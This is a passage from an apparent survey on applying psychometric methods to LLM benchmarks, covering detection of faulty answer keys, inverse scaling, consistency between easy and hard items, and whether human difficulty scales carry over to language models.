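| Language model | Score on the other 100 items | Answer | Mark with the wrong key (C) | Mark with the right key (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | C | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 45 | A | 0 | 0 |
| R | 60 | C | 1 | 0 |
| S | 75 | B | 0 | 1 |
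| T | 90 | B | 0 | 1 |

The two strongest language models answer this item correctly, but their answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Marks on the item then correlate at −0.58 with scores on the rest of the test, compared with 0.87 under the right key.

If an item has only two options, a swapped key reverses every mark, so the correlation changes sign but not size. With four options, the negative correlation is often weaker. Models that guess match the wrong key only a quarter of the time, so the success rate can fall only from 25 percent to zero as ability rises.

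A negative correlation can also arise by chance. Among 80 independent language models, an item with a true correlation of 0.15 will show a negative one about 9 percent of the time. Dhar and colleagues found that an item's discrimination hardly carries over from one language to another, so a negative value in one language is weak evidence about the item itself.

### Searching for faulty items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of reporting only a total score. If the total contains all the information about ability, they show, the answers must follow the Rasch model. Every item's chance of success then rises with ability. Under local independence, the answers to items $j$ and $k$ are related only through ability, so

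$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}(P_j, P_k) \geq 0$$

If the chance of success on every item rises with ability, the chances for any two items cannot have a negative covariance. An item's average correlation with the other items should therefore not be negative, and neither should its correlation with the total score. The same holds for its scalability, which compares its covariances with the other items to what chance would produce.

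The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 language models per benchmark. Experts reviewed the 50 items on each benchmark that looked most suspicious by their average tetrachoric correlation. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark with the highest rate, they confirmed faults in 84 percent of the 50 items.

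Some items had faults other than wrong answer keys. In a school mathematics problem from GSM8K, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam question, the scanned text had the Thai numeral three where the original probably had seven, which removed the correct option. A safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and language models that wrote about actual birds scored higher than those that understood the slang.

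The 84 percent should be compared with the rate of faults among all items, which can be high. People who inspected the first 100 GSM8K items in the same collection of results found about 30 invalid, and more than nine in ten of those had grading problems. Items picked at random from those 100 would therefore have been invalid about 30 percent of the time.

Such faults can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after an earlier team revised the benchmark.

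### The four-parameter audit

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven benchmarks with the answers of 114 language models from 2023 to 2026. They used a four-parameter response model, which adds a ceiling $d_j$ to the three-parameter one:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely able language model matches the key. For most items it should be close to 1. If the ceiling is 0, the curve falls from $c_j$ to 0 as ability rises, even though the discrimination $a_j$ is positive. For example, with $c_j$ = 0.8, $a_j$ = 2 and $b_j$ = 0, the chance of success is 0.70 at an ability of −1 and 0.10 at an ability of 1.

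For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and another with it fixed at 0. Their indicator is the difference in how well the two explain the answers:

$$\Delta\ell_j = \ell_j(d_j=0) - \ell_j(d_j=1)$$

$\ell_j$ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve gives the observed answers a higher probability. The indicator is positive when the falling curve fits better, which happened for 874 of 19,164 items. Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95 percent had a wrong answer key, not counting items whose best answer was a matter of opinion.

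The flagged items made up 32 percent of the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, which tests whether an AI judge can pick the better of two replies, but only about 0.4 percent of the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. Multiple choice avoids grading problems like the one with "$7.00", and a mathematical answer is easier to check than a preference between replies. Land and Bikel traced many of the faults to mechanical rules for deciding which reply was better. In one item, the preferred reply claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

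The 95 percent figure depends on another language model, GPT-5.4, which judged which keys were wrong after being given arguments from strong language models on both sides. Leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the analysis hardly changed the ranking of items by how suspect their keys were (rank correlation 0.999). But if strong language models make the same mistake on an item, that could both raise the indicator and lead GPT-5.4 to judge a correct key wrong. This is a realistic worry because *ADAGE* (2026), a study of analogy questions in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, found that language models that fail an item tend to choose the same wrong option.

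Experts wrote the questions in GPQA Diamond, and two other experts had to be able to answer each one. Land and Bikel treated all the answer keys as correct, yet the indicator flagged six of the 165 items. On these, weaker language models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible option that the key marks wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models' answers alone cannot show whether the stronger models were misled or the key is wrong. Nobody rechecked the six keys, so some of them may be wrong.

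The method also misses the most extreme disagreements with the answer key. On 27 items, none of the text-generating language models gave the keyed answer, and the fit had to exclude these items because they don't distinguish weak test-takers from strong ones.

### Scalability coefficients and the case for one dimension

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for bad items without assuming a particular curve. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function of the first item's marks that best predicts the second item's marks. They take the share of variance this function explains and make it positive or negative to match the direction of the association. They then average an item's results over all the other items and treat a low average as a sign that the item may be bad.

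Suppose half of the language models pass item 1. Of those, 80 percent also pass item 2, compared with 40 percent of those that fail item 1. The variance of item 2 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of it, so the coefficient is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. If the relationship were reversed, the best non-decreasing function would be flat and explain none of the variance, so the published definition would give 0 for two right-or-wrong items. However, the paper describes negative values for wrong answer keys, which would require fitting a decreasing function in such cases. Under either method, a wrong key lowers the average coefficient.

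The researchers tested the coefficient on items already labelled good or bad. The chance that it ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one was 0.91 for high school mathematics, 0.87 for GSM8K and 0.86 for five MMLU subjects. Ordinary correlations between items did about as well, at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87. Some of the labels came from *Fantastic Bugs*, in which reviewers had looked at items that correlated poorly with the others. Faulty items that correlated well were less likely to be reviewed, so these labels favour any statistic based on correlations.

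Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue assume that one ability dominates because language models are all trained to predict internet text. They expect this shared objective to outweigh later training in following instructions. But a shared objective can't explain how language models differ, and *AI Cartography* finds separate abilities for mathematics and instruction-following, which counts against the assumption. The coefficient's success on five MMLU subjects is weak support for the assumption, since the coefficient can reveal a wrong answer key even when a test measures several abilities.

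### Inverse scaling with correct keys

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as language models become larger or train on more data. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected examples through a public contest, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They noted that simple true/false questions with swapped labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling, so they had people check samples from every winning task. The checkers agreed with 98 to 100 percent of the labels.

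The researchers proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Typical mistake of larger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides an instruction | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Ending it with "fonder" |
| Training text contains human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet. Is this valid? | Answering "No" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon? | Choosing "dog" |
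| Examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Judge a bad bet that happened to win, after ten bets whose results matched the odds | Calling it a good decision |

The second example is the least convincing evidence of a reasoning failure. Every correct answer in that task was "Yes", and accuracy was usually close to 0 or 100 percent. A growing preference for "No", similar to the answer preferences found in BIG-Bench Hard, would produce the same result.

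Several of the declines reversed at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM language models, which had up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of the contest's largest systems. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. The researchers suggest that medium-sized models learn to do an easier, misleading task, and only the largest learn to ignore it. On the beagle question, the smallest models answer at random, larger ones use the fact that a beagle is a dog but ignore the "not", and still larger ones take the "not" into account.

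Recovery was incomplete on some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks counted as recovering, including the one with altered quotations, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the argument about John's pet but did poorly on the quotations. Performance followed the opposite pattern on a task that required resisting instructions hidden in a text, first improving and then declining as models became better at following any instruction.

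When accuracy on an item falls and then rises as language models get larger, the sign of the item's discrimination depends on which models are tested. Suppose small, medium and large models answer an item correctly 50, 20 and 90 percent of the time. An analyst who tested only the small and medium models would suspect an error in the answer key, while one who tested only the medium and large models would think the item excellent. No two-parameter curve can describe all three groups, because it must either rise or fall throughout.

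### Newer tests of inverse scaling

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary benchmarks. Across 31 language models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the small ones outperformed the large ones on 115 of 1,485 items, by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim suspected that long answers led the large models to make mistakes, and had seven models answer the 115 items again with a limit on length. The four larger ones improved from 40 to 67 percent, while the three smaller ones fell only from 84 to 81 percent.

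A shorter answer would not help a language model match a wrong key, so the improvement suggests that many of the 115 keys were correct. It does not show that long reasoning caused the mistakes. Hakim chose the items because large language models failed them, and some of those failures were probably chance, so almost any change of wording might have raised their scores. A better comparison would have included a reworded prompt that did not ask for brevity. Shorter answers may also be easier for a program to grade correctly.

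The paper's most striking result is that large language models overtook small ones on GSM8K and on MMLU science and mathematics questions when answers had to be brief. But this involved at most 13 GSM8K items and 11 MMLU items. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, requiring brief answers did not reduce the gap.

The seven language models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the leading systems of 2025 and 2026. The six GPQA items in Land and Bikel's audit are more relevant because the audit's sample includes such systems, but those items could still have wrong answer keys.

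*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of open-weight language models that also process images, using many kinds of task. The larger version did better in 74.8 percent of comparisons. The exceptions were concentrated in visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images, and some science and mathematics tasks. Each comparison averages over a group of questions, so a few wrong answer keys are less likely to explain these exceptions than to explain a reversal on a single item. But the larger versions often had different training data too, so size may not be the cause.

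### When filtering creates the evidence

Software that allows only positive discriminations can at best fit a nearly flat curve to an inverse item, so the item looks uninformative instead of inverse.

Removing the items that don't fit raises a further problem. Suppose a benchmark has 80 reasoning items and 20 items that test whether a language model can ignore a familiar phrase. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.3, and items of different kinds at −0.1. The average correlation with the other items is then slightly negative for each familiar-phrase item (−0.02) and clearly positive for each reasoning item (0.22).

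If an analyst removes the 20 suspicious items, the ratio of the correlation matrix's first eigenvalue to its second rises from 4.4 to 35. The benchmark now looks almost perfectly unidimensional because the analyst has deleted the items that measure the second ability. If there had been 20 reasoning items and 80 of the other kind, the same rule would have deleted the reasoning items.

Truong and colleagues recognise that valid items can correlate negatively when a test measures several abilities. Suppose success on one item depends on two unrelated abilities with weights of 1 and −1, and success on another depends on them with weights of 0.5 and 1. The covariance between the items is then negative, because 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = −0.5, even if both answer keys are correct. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue likewise warn that their coefficient can flag too many items on such tests, and suggest applying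 it within each topic. However, they recommend fixing or removing bad items, scoring the language models again, and repeating the process. If the reviewer also removes valid items, each round makes the results look more unidimensional.

Land and Bikel also filter items before they estimate ability, keeping only those that correlate at more than 0.2 with the rest of their section. This removes 97 percent of the items that their indicator later flags, so those items barely affect the ability estimates. Most of the detections don't depend on the filter, since precision in the top 200 was still 92 percent without it.

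The best way to avoid the circularity problem is to have an expert judge items without knowing which language models passed them. The statistics are used only to choose which items the expert reads first. A doctor who finds that an answer key contradicts basic physiology has a reason to correct it that doesn't depend on any statistical model of the responses. If the key and grading are sound, the item should stay in the benchmark, and its negative correlation is evidence about the language models.

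This works only if the experts judge the items independently of the statistics. A reviewer who knows that an item was flagged may be quicker to call it ambiguous, so it would help to mix in unflagged items and hide which are which. It would also help to have experts answer each item before they see the key. If corrected items go back into the response matrix and valid inverse items stay in it, an analyst can test whether one dimension explains the responses without having removed the evidence against it.

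## Does passing hard items imply passing easy ones?

Analysts find inverse items by comparing strong language models with weak ones. A single model can also unexpectedly fail an easier item after solving a hard one. The Stanford HAI article *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes AI that can solve a complex differential equation but might also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Anecdotes like this don't show how often such failures occur, or how often they would occur in a test-taker that met every psychometric assumption.

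Strictly read, the claim that passing hard items implies passing easy ones means that a test-taker who passes an item never fails an easier one. Real answers never follow this Guttman pattern exactly. A weaker reading, a common item order, requires only that test-takers pass easier items more often. The falling accuracy curves in *ZipBench* fit this weaker reading, at least for averages over many items. But a developer who wants to skip the easy tests needs the model to pass easy items so often that testing them would waste time.

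Suppose a language model passes 95 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones. Whether 95 percent is good enough depends on the use. Even at 99 percent, the model would complete a job of 50 easy steps without a mistake only 61 percent of the time, if errors are independent.

### How many failures to expect

The one-parameter (Rasch) response model gives a baseline for how often a test-taker passes a hard item but fails an easier one. Suppose a test-taker has a 0.5 chance of passing a hard item, and an easier item is 2 units lower on the difficulty scale. The test-taker then has a 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, chance of passing the easier item and fails it 12 percent of the time. Because the model assumes local independence, this failure rate is the same whether or not the test-taker passed the hard item. In 1,000 attempts at both items, the test-taker would pass only the hard item about 60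 times and only the easier item about 440 times.

Only failures beyond this baseline count against the assumption of a common item order. For other cases, the baseline follows from

$$\frac{1-P_E}{P_E} = e^{-d}\,\frac{1-P_H}{P_H}$$

$P_H$ and $P_E$ are the chances of success on the hard and the easy item, and $d$ is the gap between their difficulties. Each unit of difficulty divides the odds of failure by about 2.7:

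| Gap in difficulty | Failures on the easy item if the hard item's chance is 0.5 | Failures on the easy item if the hard item's chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In a group of mixed ability, models that pass the hard item are more likely to pass the easy one, because they are more likely to be strong. Suppose half of a group of language models have abilities 2 units above the hard item's difficulty and half are 2 units below it. If the easy item is again 2 units easier than the hard one, 26 percent of the whole group will fail the easy item, but only about 8 percent of those that passed the hard one will.

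The small percentages at the bottom of the table depend on the Rasch model's assumption that the chance of success approaches 1 as items get easier. If a language model instead slips on 2 percent of all items regardless of difficulty, its failure rate will stay at or above 2 percent however easy the items are. The four-parameter response model allows for a ceiling below 1 on the chance of success, but a developer has to test easy items to find that ceiling because results on hard items give almost no information about it.

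### ConsisEval's ordered pairs

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConsisEval, a benchmark that tests this question directly. It includes 732 easy items from existing benchmarks: 298 school mathematics problems that need three steps, 164 short programming tasks, and 270 instructions with a single constraint, such as avoiding commas. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of each item, and human annotators chose and corrected the best draft.

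The steps or knowledge needed for the easy item had to be a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. For example, an easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The matching hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. Ranking these by difficulty doesn't require surveying people, because the usual way to count the windows is to count the bedrooms first.

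The main measure is the consistency score, the chance that a language model solves the easy item of a pair given that it has solved the hard one:

$$CS = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

$P(a_i)$ is the chance of solving the easy item of pair $i$ in one attempt, and $P(b_i)$ is the chance of solving the hard one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 language models, 92.2 percent:

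| Domain | Hard items right | Easy items right | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

Yang and colleagues didn't test people, but they argue that a person would in theory score 100 percent, apart from careless mistakes. Language models should get the same allowance. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 98 percent of the time, so it solves a three-step problem 94 percent of the time. A harder version adds more steps to the same three. Even when the model solves the harder version, it can still slip on the easy one, because that is a separate attempt. Its consistency score would be 94 percent, even though it is always more likely to solve the easy version than the hard one.

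The consistency score is an average of the success rates on easy items, with more weight on pairs whose hard item the language model usually solves. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of solving the easy item and a 0.9 chance of solving the hard item in one pair, and chances of 0.5 and 0.1 in another. Its average success rate on easy items is 72.5 percent, but its consistency score is 90.5 percent. Yang and colleagues found that the score was higher than easy accuracy for every language model, and suggest that answering hard questions correctly helps with easy ones. The formula can't show such an effect, because it treats the two attempts as independent. The score is higher than easy accuracy because a pair built from a simple starting problem tends to have high chances on both items.

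The score also doesn't show whether the easy items are easier for a language model than the hard ones. A model with a 0.9 chance of passing every easy item would score 90 percent whether its chance on the hard items was 0.5 or 0.99. Yang and colleagues considered counting the pairs in which the easy item had the higher chance of success, which would have tested the order directly. They dropped the idea because it would have taken too many attempts to tell two similar chances apart. The averages in the table do have the expected order in all three domains, as do those of the other 18 language models.

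A second measure, the relative consistency score, is meant to show how much room for improvement there is at a given level of capability. It places the consistency score between two limits:

$$RCS = \frac{CS - CS_{\text{low}}}{CS_{\text{upp}} - CS_{\text{low}}}$$

The lower limit is the model's accuracy on the easy items. The upper limit is the score it would get if its chance of success on every easy item exceeded its chance on the paired hard item by exactly the average gap. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo's limits were 85.5 and 93.0 percent, and its relative score was 34.8 percent. The much weaker Llama 2 70B had a relative score of 81.5 percent.

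The upper limit can be impossible for strong language models to reach. GPT-4 Turbo's average gap in programming was 4.7 percentage points, so if it solved a hard item every time, it would have to solve the easy partner 104.7 percent of the time to reach the limit. The limits can also be so close together that the relative score is almost meaningless. Claude 3 Opus had a relative score of 0.6 percent in mathematics, where its limits were only 1.6 points apart.

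Yang and colleagues also read through cases where GPT-4 did worse on the easy mathematics item than on its harder partner. In one, it reached the right answer but then took an extra step because the question contained unnecessary information. In others, it used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's, misread what the question asked for, counted from day 1 instead of day 0, or solved an equation incorrectly. People make the same mistakes, and describing them doesn't explain why GPT-4 made them on the easy item and not on the hard one. Yang and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear.

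### Items that people expect to be easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared success across a wide range of difficulty. They tested 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in five domains:

| Domain | Task | Basis of the difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
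| Anagram | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | How little known the given city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's judgements of difficulty |
| Transforms | Edit or rearrange information, such as a conference schedule | Amount of text and of change |

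A survey of mostly non-experts provided a common difficulty scale from 0 to 100. An item's difficulty is the percentage of the time that respondents expect an average person to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35. Each language model received every item in 15 wordings, at temperature zero.

Success fell as difficulty rose in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. This supports the claim that language models pass easier items more often, even when the difficulty ratings come from people's expectations. But Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which errors were improbable, although GPT-4 came close in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent success at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty,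 with no clear gain on easy ones.

The "less reliable" in the paper's title refers partly to a measure called difficulty concordance, which is high when success drops sharply at some level of difficulty. Suppose one language model passes 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0 percent of the items at five levels of increasing difficulty, and another passes 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent. The second has a higher average (70 percent against 50) and still does better on easier items, but its concordance is lower, and users can't fully trust it at any level. A fall in concordance is therefore a reason to keep testing models on easy items, but it is not evidence against a common order of item difficulty.

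"Easiest" is also relative to the domain. Zhou and colleagues sorted each domain's items by difficulty into 30 groups of equal size, so the lowest group can still contain hard items. They acknowledge that ratings are high in some domains because most people can't answer the questions. In the locality domain, even a question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92. Failures on short additions and three-letter anagrams are better evidence that language models fail on items people expect them to get right.

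Users do not reliably catch such errors themselves. In a second survey, participants judged whether the language models' answers were right. They rarely mistook wrong answers for right ones on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check, but such mistakes were not rare elsewhere.

### Newer language models

Neither study included the reasoning models released from late 2024 onwards, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Zhou and colleagues say that such systems may behave differently. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (October 2025) still cites ConsisEval when it describes the inconsistency as a current problem. But the 92.2 percent figure comes from a January 2024 model and is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. The evidence on newer systems comes from studies with other designs.

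Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether language models had really mastered 15 old benchmarks on which scores had levelled off. They gave the items to several language models and inspected by hand every item that at least one of them got wrong. They then corrected or removed the faulty items, which had caused 77 percent of the errors on one set of simple word problems (SVAMP). The errors that remained were genuine. Here are the numbers for mathematics, with benchmarks in rough order of difficulty by content:

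| Benchmark | Items | o1 (high effort) | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | GPT-4o (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SingleEq | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiArith | 171 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SVAMP | 273 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 274 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 268 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 22 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o made most of their errors on high school mathematics, as expected if difficulty follows a common order. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made too few errors to show any order. Across all 14 text benchmarks, o1 made 13 errors on 2,752 items, about 0.5 percent. Five of the 13 errors were among the 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to. Several other language models, including o3-mini, failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, in which the "it" in "it got full of ink" refers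 to the coffee.

So o1, which did well on harder mathematics, was also very reliable on elementary mathematics, though less so on everyday language. It made no errors on the 694 items in the four simplest benchmarks, but its true error rate on such items could still be as high as 0.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Reasoning can raise scores without changing the order of difficulty. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports how well Anthropic's Claude answered questions about sentences of increasing grammatical complexity. Without reasoning, Claude correctly answered 99 percent of the easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences, 96 percent of the medium ones and 45 percent of the hard ones. With reasoning, the figures were 100, 94 and 73 percent. On medium questions about simple but implausible sentences, however, accuracy fell from 95 to 83 percent with reasoning.

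*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (September 2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated on items that required reasoning with probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. A genetics teacher would expect errors on these items, so the result is evidence against the idea that current systems fail at random across all levels of difficulty.

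### What makes easy items go wrong

Random variation between runs accounts for some of the failures. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an informal test by an AI vendor, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Eleven of the 53 models gave the right answer (drive) on the first run, but only five of those gave it in all ten runs of a repeat test. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten. A model with a 0.7 chance of success will usually pass a single test and look reliable, and one with a 0.9 chance will get ten out of ten about a third of the time. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 language models as tools for medical assessment, also reports that several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another.

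Other failures recur on particular kinds of item. Vendrow and colleagues found that three language models almost always named the first event when asked which of two events happened second. All three failed more than 85 percent of the new questions the researchers wrote of this kind. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. For example, it correctly calculated that a school trip would need exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. An evaluator can identify the items on which this model is more likely to fail, but can't predict whether it will fail on a given run.

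In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of explanations on reasoning models. They generated arithmetic word problems that require several simple deductions, and gave each language model five attempts at each problem. By the usual definition of their measure, a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Even so, o1 solved only half of the problems in one of the simpler settings. If o1 had a 0.5 chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would have failed all five attempts on only about 3 percent of them, so most of these failures can't be random variation between runs.

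Irrelevant detail made the same problems harder. When Malek and colleagues added 60 irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell in all four settings, from 75 to 50 percent in one and from 65 to 25 percent in another. Each setting had only 20 problems, but o1 also did worse in all four. The added sentences also made the text longer, which may be part of the cause. Irrelevant detail can explain why a language model fails an easy item and passes a harder one if the harder item uses information that is irrelevant to the easy one. This might apply to GPT-4's extra step in ConsisEval.

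Tokenisation, the splitting of text into chunks that are often whole words, can hide the letters inside a word from a language model. When asked to count occurrences in short paragraphs, DeepSeek-R1 was correct 95 percent of the time for words but only 5 percent for single characters. GPT-4o scored 100 and 15 percent. Malek and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation, but a letter usually occurs far more often in a paragraph than any one word, so there is also more to count. o1 scored 100 percent on both tasks, so a model can overcome the obstacle. Tokenisation may explain failures on anagrams, but it is unlikely to explain those on pronouns or school buses.

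Memorised hard items have the largest effect in these studies. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial by changing a few words or numbers. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can become the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. In the trivial version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so they can pair off and all turn maroon.

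Every language model did worse on the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94 percent of the originals and 63 percent of the trivial versions, and o3 solved 88 and 74 percent. In 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution that almost exactly matched the original puzzle's. To check whether the familiar wording was to blame, the researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons:

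| Language model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All of them did better in the new setting, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the failures. o3 did equally well on the original and trivial versions of these 64 items, but the marking may have affected this result. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94 percent of all 97 originals, it must have solved at least 58 of these 64, or 91 percent. The table gives 72 percent, so the runs or the marking must have differed between the two sets of results.

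These reversals are too large to be noise. But a famous puzzle is hard only for someone who hasn't seen the solution, and a language model whose training data included it many times may only need to recall it. Rewriting the originals in new settings too, so that recall doesn't help, would show whether models still do better on them than on the trivial versions.

The puzzles are one example of a broader problem, which is that people label some items as easy even though they are hard for language models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual items, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. If we estimated difficulty from language models' answers, these items would be among the hardest, so a language model that solved an advanced mathematics problem and then failed them would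 not be failing easy items after passing a hard one.

Tedious items raise the same issue. Malek and colleagues regard counting words in a longer text as more tedious but not more difficult. But if a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time and a 100-step task only 37 percent. Calling both tasks easy ignores the number of steps, which largely determines whether the model succeeds. One remedy is to rate each item's demands separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this on 18 scales, so an item can be low on one and high on another.

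Long reasoning might also cause failures on easy items, for example if a language model keeps repeating itself and never finishes. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compared each language model's five easiest and five hardest problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most reasoning models looped more often on the hard problems. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 looped more often on the easy ones, but with so few problems this is only weak evidence that training can produce such a pattern.

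### Running the same pair many times

One answer per item isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a language model attempts 1,000 pairs of easy and hard items once and fails 50 of the easy items. It passes 80 percent of the hard items overall and 80 percent of those paired with the 50 failures, so in 40 pairs it passes the hard item and fails the easy one. This could happen because every easy item has a 5 percent chance of failure, or because the model always fails the same 50 easy items and never fails the others.

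Rerunning the 40 easy items that the language model failed would show whether the failures were random or persistent. The model would pass about 38 of them if the failures were random and none if they were persistent. The first run gives the same accuracy and consistency score in both cases, but if the failures are persistent, an evaluator can find the kinds of item the model fails and warn users about them.

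To tell whether a model is more likely to pass the harder item in a pair than the easier one, an evaluator needs good estimates of both probabilities. With 20 attempts per item, a true difference between 0.95 and 0.85 is about one standard error, and it takes around 70 attempts per item for the difference to reach two. For the largest and the commercial language models, ConsisEval stopped after three attempts if at least one was right. An item with a 0.9 chance of success would pass all three attempts 73 percent of the time and so appear perfectly reliable. Three attempts are adequate for averages over hundreds of items but not for judging single pairs.

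Among hundreds of pairs, some will also look reversed by chance. The evaluator can use half of the attempts to find pairs that look reversed and the other half to check them. The attempts should use several wordings of each item and the settings that users have, because attempts at temperature zero would mostly repeat the same answer. If the language model fails the easy item in one wording but passes it in the others, the wording is the likely cause. If it fails the easy item in every wording and keeps passing the hard one, the order is reversed for that model.

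Other language models should then attempt the same pair of items. If they all find the supposedly easy item harder, the difficulty rating is wrong for language models, but the models may still share an order of difficulty. If only some of them do, no single order of difficulty fits all the models.

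## Do difficulty and ability scales carry over from people to language models?

Exam boards often know from earlier candidates how hard an item is for people. If the same order of difficulty held for language models, a developer could use it to predict which items a model will fail, and could place the model on a human scale, for example at the level of an average final-year pupil. The human order carries over only weakly on ordinary exams, but much better when the tasks range from trivial to very long.

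### Differential item functioning

Test makers check for differential item functioning (DIF), a failure of measurement invariance on a single item, mainly to find unfair questions. For example, a mathematics question written in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

Suppose an analyst takes all the students and chatbots that got exactly 14 of 20 items right and compares them on a 21st item. If 80 percent of these students and 50 percent of these chatbots get it right, the odds of success are 4 to 1 for students and 1 to 1 for chatbots, which gives an odds ratio of 4. Analysts commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as large and one below 1.5 as negligible, so a difference of 80 percent against 75 percent (a ratio of 1.33) would be negligible.

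A gap in raw success rates between two groups is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). Under the Rasch model, a group with an ability of 2.2 has a 90 percent chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a group with an ability of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance. That gap involves no DIF, because a student from the second group with an ability of 2.2 would also have a 90 percent chance.

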